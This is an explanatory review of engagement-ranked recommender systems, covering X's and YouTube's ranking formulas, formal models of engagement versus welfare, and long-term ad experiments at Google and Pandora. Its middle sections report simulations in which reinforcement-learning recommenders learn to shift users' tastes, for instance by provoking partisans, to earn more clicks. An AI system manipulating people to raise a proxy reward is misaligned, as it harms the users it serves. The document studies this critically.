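# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems and the Delayed Harms Their Feedback Misses

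## How engagement ranking works and why its signal can miss later harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each person sees in a feed or list. These systems pick the next video on YouTube, the posts at the top of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), and nearly everything in TikTok's main feed. The large platforms rely heavily on engagement ranking, which orders items by how much engagement they are likely to receive. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

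Recommender systems collect enormous amounts of engagement data within seconds or minutes of showing an item, which makes engagement convenient for training a model. Effects on wellbeing, beliefs and habits can take weeks or years to appear. An effect is delayed if it appears after the system has recorded its feedback. Critics worry that feeds cause delayed harm while every metric on the company's dashboard rises. How the ranking works partly determines whether feeds do cause such harm, and whether delay is the reason it was missed.

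### The ranking pipeline

X is the best-documented case because the company has published parts of its code. When a user opens For You, X's default feed, the software first gathers a shortlist, because it cannot score every post on the platform. Search methods that take less computation than scoring select posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has reacted to before. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) puts the 2023 shortlist at roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from followed accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 code backward from the finished feed, counts about 1,700. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 code, anything older than 48 hours.

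Next, a machine-learning model uses information about the user, the post and its author to estimate the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, and so on. The default model in the 2025 code made 15 such predictions per post. The 2026 model makes about 60, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the models learn what makes a post likeable from records of past engagement, not from rules written by engineers, so code without the trained models cannot show why a particular post ranked high or low.

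The system then turns the predictions into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, which can be tested against data. Each w is the weight on that action, set by the company's judgment of what the action is worth.

The software then adjusts some of the scores. The 2026 code, for example, multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, and that of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. The software takes the top posts, mixes in advertisements, and sends about 35 posts to the screen. The user taps some of them or scrolls past, the system logs the response, and engineers use the logs to retrain the model. So the model learns from reactions to posts that an earlier version selected, and learns much less about posts that nobody saw. Later effects on the user influence this training only if they change what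 the user does in the app.

### Two posts under Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, and Narayanan says it was the first major platform to do so. It released them separately from the code because its engineers adjust them often. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, gives a fuller list, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

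In a hypothetical example, two posts are candidates for the top of one reader's feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and Post B is pointed criticism of the reader's political party from a commentator they follow.

| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
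| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Score | | | 0.208 | | 0.488 |

Post B scores more than twice as high as Post A, even though the reader is much more likely to like A and six times as likely to give negative feedback to B as to give it to A. Nearly all of B's points come from the predicted reply, and the formula has no term for whether that reply is friendly. B would rank higher until its predicted chance of negative feedback reached about 0.7%.

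Each weight in X's ranking formula multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula doesn't count reports already made. When X published a newer set of weights in 2026, with −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that reports are so rare that the model's estimate for any given viewer is tiny, and only a very large weight lets that estimate affect the order.

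A weighted sum also lets one kind of reaction make up for the absence of another. Li and Gao simulated Twitter's 2023 ranker on posts about the 2024 US election, using 2,083 settings of the weights. About three quarters of them shifted exposure toward posts linking to low-credibility sites. It helped to change the formula so that a post with few expected replies or quotes had its total score reduced. These results come from a simulation and depend on treating replies and quotes as thoughtful reactions and likes and reposts as quick ones.

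### What X has published since

X's September 2025 update revealed less about how the company weights engagement. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in it, all with a default of zero, because the live system loads the real values from elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore see which kinds of engagement X predicts, but not which of them it rewards. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that in January 2026 the company published a rewritten system built on the architecture of the Grok language model. The new system still uses the weighted sum to rank posts.

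X published the weights again in August 2026, in a much larger release that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes. Social Media Today lists them: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Tapping "not interested" carries −43. The formula now also adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts the user will spend on the post. In 2023, it gave credit for time only after the user clicked into the conversation.

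With the August weights and "not interested" as the only negative feedback, Post B still narrowly outscores Post A, 0.16 to 0.14. A bonus in the same code reverses the order. When two people follow each other, the code adds 15 to the weight of a predicted reply to an original post, which raises the reply weight on Post A, the friend's photo, to 20 and its score to 0.29. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the reason for the change in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier said the change had sharply reduced such posts, though Engadget's writer had not noticed a reduction.

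Bier's account fits poorly with Li and Gao's classification, since many of those replies were evidently not thoughtful. It also shows how quickly these settings change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, part of a running log of X's releases, lists the like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by early December 2026.

### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube had a simpler version of the same problem a decade earlier. Its recommendations favoured videos that drew clicks, and uploaders learned to get clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company changed its recommendations, and later that year its search results, to favour watch time. Views immediately fell 20 percent, the YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). The company kept the change anyway because it reasoned that viewers who stay have probably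 found something worth watching.

Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, described how this worked in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). One network narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and a second ranked those by expected watch time. The second network was a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as a click. In training, the engineers weighted each clicked video by the seconds the user then watched, and gave each video the user ignored a weight of one. The odds that the model learns this way are

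odds = (total seconds watched) ÷ (number of times users saw the video and did not click)

When clicks are rare, this is close to the video's average viewing time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A hundred people click the first, which has a lurid thumbnail, and leave after 20 seconds. Forty people click the second and stay for five minutes. Ranking by clicks favours the first video, 10% to 4%, while ranking by watch time favours the second, 12 seconds per showing to 2.

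Watch time was a better measure than clicks, but YouTube still collected it within minutes of the click, so it could not capture effects that appeared weeks or months later. It also did not measure whether long viewing was good for the viewer, which YouTube later tried to address with satisfaction surveys.

### Revealed and stated preference

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, the economic term for what people want as inferred from what they do. Economists distinguish these from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Experiments at the company had found that people spend more time on the engagement-ranked feed than on the chronological one, so their revealed preference is for the engagement-ranked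 feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts, the users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked.

Survey answers and clicks can both misrepresent what is good for someone. People give survey answers that sound respectable, so a person who asks for "more documentaries" may be happier with football clips. People also click on things they regret. A survey answered right after reading can correct a misreading of a click, but it comes nearly as early as the click, so it can't reflect effects that haven't happened yet.

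### Time scales, A/B tests and effect sizes

Before changing a ranking, a company normally runs an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on live users. It might give one percent of users the new version for two weeks and compare them with users on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference beyond random noise must come from the change. Companies look at both engagement and retention, which is whether and how often users come back over weeks or months.

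The training signal arrives within seconds and an ordinary A/B test takes days or weeks, but a change in mood, belief or habit may take months or years. An A/B test can also miss effects for reasons unrelated to its length. If a new ranking makes public argument nastier for everybody, users on the old version experience that too, so comparing the two groups understates the effect.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that lets them compare results from different scales. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and someone who moves up 0.2 SD from the middle passes about 8 percent of the others. The meaning of an effect depends on what the SD was measured across. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, where one SD is the spread of ratings across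 tweets in the chronological feed. A 0.47 SD increase in people's depression scores would mean something very different and be far more alarming.

Small effects take large studies to detect. As a rule of thumb, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD) needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. If a feed lowers wellbeing by 0.01 SD a month, the loss after two weeks is 0.005 SD, and detecting it would take 640,000 people per group. After a year the loss is 0.12 SD, and about 1,100 per group would be enough. A platform can easily log the clicks of 640,000 people, but getting that many to answer a wellbeing survey is much harder.

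### Delay, proxy and incentive

There are at least three ways a company could miss a harm, or appear to.

Under the delay explanation, the system misses the harm because it records its signal before the harm occurs. For example, someone might watch short videos in bed for an extra half hour each night, enjoy each one, and say so if asked at the time. Three months later they are tired all day, which no question asked on the first night could have detected.

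Under the proxy explanation, the signal measures something other than what matters from the start. For example, the reader dislikes Post B immediately, but the system counts the angry reply in the post's favour. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, that fits this pattern. The researchers surveyed each user's personal values and compared the For You feed with the feed of followed accounts. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. This mismatch may or may not harm the user.

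Under the incentive explanation, the company knew or could have known of the harm, but acting on it would have cost money. For example, a year-long test might show that switching off autoplay after midnight improves sleep but cuts advertising revenue by one percent, and management might shelve the result. Critics have made this kind of charge about Facebook's 2018 ranking change. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds* describes the ordinary pressure behind such choices, with companies rewarding product teams for short-term gains in usage and investors rewarding companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers.

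Two kinds of experiment can help show whether feedback missed a harm because the harm came late or because the company measured the wrong thing. The first tries a different measure without changing the timing. If users' answers to a good question on the first day already show that the new ranking leaves them worse off, the company was measuring the wrong thing, and waiting longer would not have helped. The second extends the test with the same measure. If users with the old and new rankings give the same answers at two weeks but different answers by month twelve, and nothing recorded early on predicted the difference, delay is the better explanation.

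The incentive explanation concerns what people inside the company knew and did, so experiments on users can't establish it. Establishing it requires dated records of what staff had measured, who read the results and what happened to the proposed fix. It would also be evidence if the company had already developed a fix and adopted it within weeks of a lawsuit. Bier's remark that X was aware of the trouble with angry replies is a small piece of such evidence, though he didn't say how long the company had known.

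The explanations can be true at the same time. A company that judges its teams by the quarter has little reason to run a year-long test, so it misses delayed harms it could have detected. The Knight-Georgetown Institute report therefore recommends requiring platforms to run holdout experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for 12 months or more, and to disclose the metrics by which they judge their product teams.

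Retention is a slower signal than clicks, and it is easy to use because companies already track it. It falls when harm drives people away, but it misses harm to people who keep coming back. Someone who sleeps badly because he can't put his phone down returns every night and is counted as a retained user.

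## Formal models in which engagement rises while welfare falls

People who can't put their phones down watch more than they want to. An engineer who takes watching as evidence of wanting will conclude that they are enjoying themselves and give them more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mistake mathematically. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

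The company in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Its incentives therefore don't explain what goes wrong.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A user in the model scrolls through items one at a time, and two selves share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only its interests as the user's welfare. Four numbers describe the situation:

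- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. It has a 1 − q chance of losing interest after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The expected number of these unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p), and each one wastes W. Adding the phases gives

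welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the company gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
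| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the company raises p, every A/B test shows longer sessions, until the user abruptly quits the day after his engagement peaks. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. This is because the company can lengthen sessions by raising p a little more as long as any welfare remains.

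Better content can produce the same session statistics. Suppose the company keeps p at 0 and finds better videos, which raise q to about 0.929 and v to about 1.529. Sessions again last 14 items, but welfare is 7.4 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If v rises by 0.4 times p in the same example, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions last almost 19 items. A company that removed all tempting content would therefore leave this user worse off than at p = 0.5.

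Engagement can also rise while welfare falls even when users have no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos may hold people longer than one good short video because they take longer to get what they came for. With p = 0, q = 0.95 and v = 1.2, sessions last 20 items and welfare is 4, compared with 10 items and a welfare of 5 before. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best content, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and lower value.

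### How a company could notice

The harm in this model happens during the session, so it fits the proxy explanation and not the delay explanation. A company could detect it by asking people right after a session whether the time was well spent.

The company would have to use its users' answers carefully, though. Kleinberg and colleagues propose checking whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, but their theorem implies that this check can be falsely reassuring. When q is larger than p, very long sessions are mostly ones the user wanted to be long, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. In the example with p = 0.8, their formula gives an average welfare of about −0.3 for a nine-item session and 1.1 for a twenty-item session. The company would find its happiest users in its longest sessions, even though raising p from 0 to 0.8 had cut average welfare from 5 to 1.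 It could detect the drop by comparing average answers under the old and new content.

Departures are also informative, because people have different alternatives. A user with the same tastes but W = 1.2 leaves when p reaches about 0.71. If the company raises p from 0.7 to 0.8, that user leaves, while the user with W = 1 views 14 items per session instead of 12.3. Average session length among visitors rises, but the two users' combined viewing falls from about 25 items to 14. This is one reason companies track retention.

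Design features can also reveal p. Autoplay raises it by giving the reflective self fewer chances to intervene. A suggested break helps people stop if they are watching only because they are hooked, but has little effect on those who still want to watch. If many people leave at the break, the content was probably moreish.

### Separating value from temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, its immediate pull. One of the three once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

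Anwar and colleagues assume that choices and ratings both depend on enrichment and temptation, but that ratings give enrichment more weight because people reflect before rating. Suppose enrichment counts for a quarter of a choice and three quarters of a rating, with temptation making up the rest. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating of 6.5. A cat video with enrichment 2 and temptation 8 has a choice score of 6.5 and a rating of 3.5, so people pick the cat video but rate the documentary higher. If the weights are known, the two scores give two equations in two unknowns, and a company can solve for enrichment. In practice, the company must also estimate the weights and ask users how worthwhile their time off the platform is.

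Recommending the most enriching items can still fail, because users may ignore them. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, ranking by clicks gave people more enrichment than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were worse than what was on it, because it kept people away from those alternatives. Anwar and colleagues' method beat both, but they tested it on users simulated with their own model. A further test combined real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset with simulated clicks. The approach suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed like X's, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

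### Why a longer horizon can make things worse

In the models so far, the feed doesn't change what people like. If it does, and the change comes slowly, engineers can try to account for it by training the system on results over weeks instead of seconds. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most total reward over some period, called the horizon. But if the reward is still engagement, a system with a long horizon may be able to earn more of it by changing the user.

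In a hypothetical example, a reader clicks 40% of the left-wing articles he sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. Ten right-wing articles in a row would anger him so much that he would click 75% of left-wing articles from then on. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show him a right-wing article. Over 30 articles, however, showing only left-wing ones yields 12 clicks, while provoking him first yields 1 + 15 = 16. Provoking him first produces more clicks whenever he sees at least 19 articles. A system that maximizes total clicks over that many articles could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

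Shortening the horizon helps in this example, but not in every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sorts out a disagreement among earlier researchers about this. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence and leaves the system too little time to recover the reward it would give up to exert others. But some incentives to influence people remain even at a horizon of one step, and a longer horizon can remove others. For instance, a system that counts next year's visits loses reward if it annoys people into leaving.

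In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed that it is also hard to keep a system short-sighted. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method keeps the algorithm from learning to act on it, and revealed if the method allows the algorithm to learn to do so.

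"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" tests this with a simple game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. The learning algorithms were set to maximize only the current round's score, so they should never learn to cooperate, and under ordinary training they didn't. The paper then adds population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with altered copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate had often cooperated the round before, so they scored better and spread. With large populations, cooperation became common even though every copy was short-sighted. A company selects in the same way, but more slowly, when it keeps whichever version of its ranking won a month-long A/B test.

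### What the simulations of changing users found

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers used the service more if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. The extra drift disappeared below 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders learn to exploit the incentive. The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This prevented the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

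The readers in this simulation would have changed regardless of what the recommender did, so the experiment shows only that a training method can make them change faster.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase later engagement. To test for it, Kasirzadeh and Evans ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

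Their simulated recommender chose 30 articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users ranged from strong left to strong right. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, a rule that greatly simplifies findings from studies of real social media users. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that reliably finds the best strategy in small problems.

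The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side for another quarter, and mostly articles from the user's own side for the rest. It did this to partisans of both sides, including some with profiles absent from its training. It did not do this to the centrist, because no article it could show would change that user's clicks.

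A much cruder strategy earned about as many clicks. It recommended ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though an alternative did nearly as well. The result also means that a company could have given up tampering here and lost almost no clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such a strategy harms simulated users. Each user's tastes were represented as a direction on a circle, and drifted toward tastes the user expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose less randomly when their tastes pointed in certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes toward those directions. The paper scored what users consumed against their current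 tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting people's tastes far from where they started and making them more alike. Its recommendations had no value when judged by people's original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues then penalized a long-horizon recommender for moving people away from their original tastes or from those they would have had with a random feed. This largely fixed the problem, but engagement fell by almost 30 percent, to below that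 of the short-sighted system, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

A random feed may not be the right standard. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some changes in their tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A feed that taught him to enjoy them would count as a harmful influence under the penalty, though he would be grateful. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender needs information about which preferences people want to have. They concede that it might then try to change those wishes as well.

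### How well the assumptions hold

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item is an independent draw from the same pool and that the feed doesn't adapt during a session, whereas real feeds adapt constantly. They relaxed a related assumption by letting items lose value steadily instead of having interest end all at once, and users in the model behaved in much the same way. The model's users also never change, which is a more serious limit for studying delayed harm. Watching today does not make anyone more likely to get hooked tomorrow, so the model doesn't include habits or addiction in the usual sense.

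The assumption that users are self-aware matters more. They don't need to know p or q, but they must correctly predict how worthwhile a visit will be, which is why they quit as soon as welfare reaches zero. Suppose p rises to 0.9 in the worked example, but the user still believes it is 0.8. He expects a welfare of 1 and keeps opening the app, but his sessions last 19 items and his actual welfare is −4. Because he stays, the company doesn't get the warning his departure would have given. Field experiments have found self-control problems with social media, but that doesn't show how well people foresee them.

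Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated people who learn the consequences of their use partly through habit and partly through planning. With a recommender that maximized engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly developed an addiction-like pattern of use. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. Whether people quit, as Kleinberg's users do, may therefore depend on how much of the content they find addictive. Adding a second component that discouraged long sessions reduced the addiction-like pattern in the simulation.

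A self-aware user could also try to train the feed by refusing content he will regret, a strategy Shirali (2025) analyzes in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. If a tempting video holds people for 20 minutes on average and a worthwhile one for 5, the user has to refuse the tempting one more than three quarters of the time before the system gains by recommending the other. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so the strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that a signal requiring a little extra effort, such as an additional click to say "I don't want this", can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

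Livella's and Shirali's results are theoretical too, and every simulation of changing tastes described here used a rule its designers wrote for how those tastes change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The simulations give good reason to think that a capable algorithm will find this strategy where it exists. They can't show how often real people's tastes can be changed this way, or whether changing them would bring in enough clicks to make up for those lost.

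### Whether deployed systems do this

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned to change people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice, and the later evidence is indirect.

Companies do use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that YouTube tested on live traffic. The system counted reward over 4 to 10 hours and changed watch time by less than one percent. With that horizon, it could be rewarded for prolonging an evening's viewing, but not for clicks gained by changing someone's politics over several months. The published account of the system reports no explicit safeguards for safety, quality or diversity.

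*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that a service whose posts are called Pins raised both engagement and retention in long-running A/B tests. The service trained its models on early signs of long-term use, including "rabbit hole" browsing from one Pin to another. The gains are equally consistent with people finding more of what they like and with people finding it harder to stop.

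The closest real-world evidence of a loop between user and system comes from a 2026 field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial behaviour, and the recommender learned from how people responded. Engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. *Unintended Consequences* attributes this mainly to the recommender changing what it showed people, since the mix of categories in their feeds shifted. The feedback had a lasting, unplanned effect, but the platform's campaign started it, and the recommender may only have discovered interests that people already had.

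Proving user tampering would be difficult even with full access to a company's systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would require an investigator to compare the real recommender with one trained on people whose tastes recommendations can't affect. No such people exist, so the comparison needs a simulator built from user data. Carroll and colleagues tested such a simulator on artificial users whose true tastes they knew. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's combined score, at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

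## Company experiments run long enough to catch delayed effects

A company can find out how a change affects people over a year without a simulator, by leaving an A/B test running, but few tests last that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities put the usual length at three days to three months. At least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Two of the best documented concern advertising, where a delayed loss of users or clicks costs the company money.

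### Ads blindness at Google

People who click on a few useless ads learn to ignore the rest. Google's researchers call this fall in users' general readiness to click on ads "ads blindness", and they call the opposite "ads sightedness". A two-week test of showing more ads will mostly miss ads blindness, because users haven't had time to learn and clicks go up when there are more ads to click on.

Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. After three months, the two groups differ both because one has more ads on the page today and because its members have changed their habits. The change in habits often accounts for much less of the difference than the extra ads do. The direct effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to Google's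 system, which can hide the effect of the changed habits. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these variations with a statistical model.

Instead, they changed the experiment by giving both groups the same page when the treatment ended and continuing to count clicks. Suppose users who had the ordinary number of ads all along now click on an ad in 10% of their searches, while users who just had three months of extra ads do so in 9.5%. Both groups now see the same number of ads, so the difference must come from what they saw before.

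This method gives no answer until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, Google added another group that saw the extra ads, but picked its members afresh every day from users who otherwise saw the ordinary page. On day 60, people in the long-running group have had 60 days of extra ads, and people in the daily group have had about one. Both see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in clicking again measures learning. Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case users' behaviour moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

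learned change after t days = final change × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where h is the half-life, the time users take to get halfway to their new habits. The same half-life fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

Google tracked cookies, small files that identify a browser, rather than named people. Anyone who clears cookies drops out of the study, so the results might reflect something peculiar about people who keep them for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ad quality predicted how users' behaviour would change, and there is no obvious reason it would predict a distortion caused by tracking cookies. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines quality by how relevant the ad is and how good the page behind it is. Users who had seen good ads became more willing to click, and those who had seen bad ads became less willing. The model behind this finding rests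 on few data points, because each required a study of about three months. It also doesn't cover changes to the design of the page, which proved much harder to predict.

In response to the results, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear. Since 2011 the auction has accounted for how showing an ad affects later clicking. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business.

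The delay explanation fits this case well. Google wanted to measure ad clicks, and the early count was wrong only because users hadn't finished reacting. Google also had a strong reason to correct the mistake, since it earns money from those clicks.

### Pandora's 21 months of extra ads

Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays music free and interrupts it with audio ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, it varied the number of ads for nine groups of listeners, each containing 1% of its users, and kept another 10% as a control group. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2018) analyzes the results for almost 35 million people.

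The groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. These schedules would have given the top group four times as many ads as the bottom one. The actual difference was smaller because Pandora couldn't always find a suitable ad to play and applied the schedules only in its mobile app. The bottom group heard about 2.7 ads an hour and the top group 5.0.

Listeners left slowly. The estimates implied that 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2% after a month and 0.7% by the end of the experiment. The gap between the groups kept growing until it settled after 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would therefore have found about a third of the eventual loss, and Google's typical three-month study would also have ended too early. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which followed more than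 seven million users for 18 months. Listening again took over a year to settle, while subscriptions to the paid version settled in under six months.

In the final month of the first experiment, each additional ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. Only 18% of that decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all, so a company that measured only the length of visits would have missed most of the decline.

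Pandora couldn't have got the same answer by comparing listeners who happened to hear more ads with those who heard fewer. City dwellers, for example, might hear more ads and also listen less for unrelated reasons. Goli and colleagues tried several standard ways of correcting for such differences, and some produced estimates implying that more ads would discourage people from buying the ad-free subscription, when the experiment showed the opposite.

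The loss was still small compared with the increase in advertising. In the last month, people in the top group listened about 3% less than the control group but heard 38% more ads per hour, so they heard roughly a third more ads in total. The long test corrected the estimate of how many listeners Pandora would lose, but it didn't show that playing fewer ads would earn more. This differs from Google's case, and it matters for the incentive explanation because a company can measure a delayed effect accurately and still find that it makes more money by ignoring it.

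### Fewer notifications, and how often results reverse

In a Facebook test of notifications, the effect reversed over time, unlike at Pandora, where it grew in the same direction. For more than a year, Facebook sent the test group only the notifications it considered relevant. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite Meta's published account, the test group at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year it was spending more.

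Perhaps people had learned that Facebook's alerts were worth opening, much as Google's users learned to trust good ads. The figures on time spent aren't enough to confirm this, although Meta, in the title of its account, credits the policy with raising satisfaction as well as use.

Instagram instead cut notifications by changing the model that selected them. The older model selected notifications that people were likely to click on, even if they would have opened the app anyway. The newer one estimated which notifications would cause activity that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

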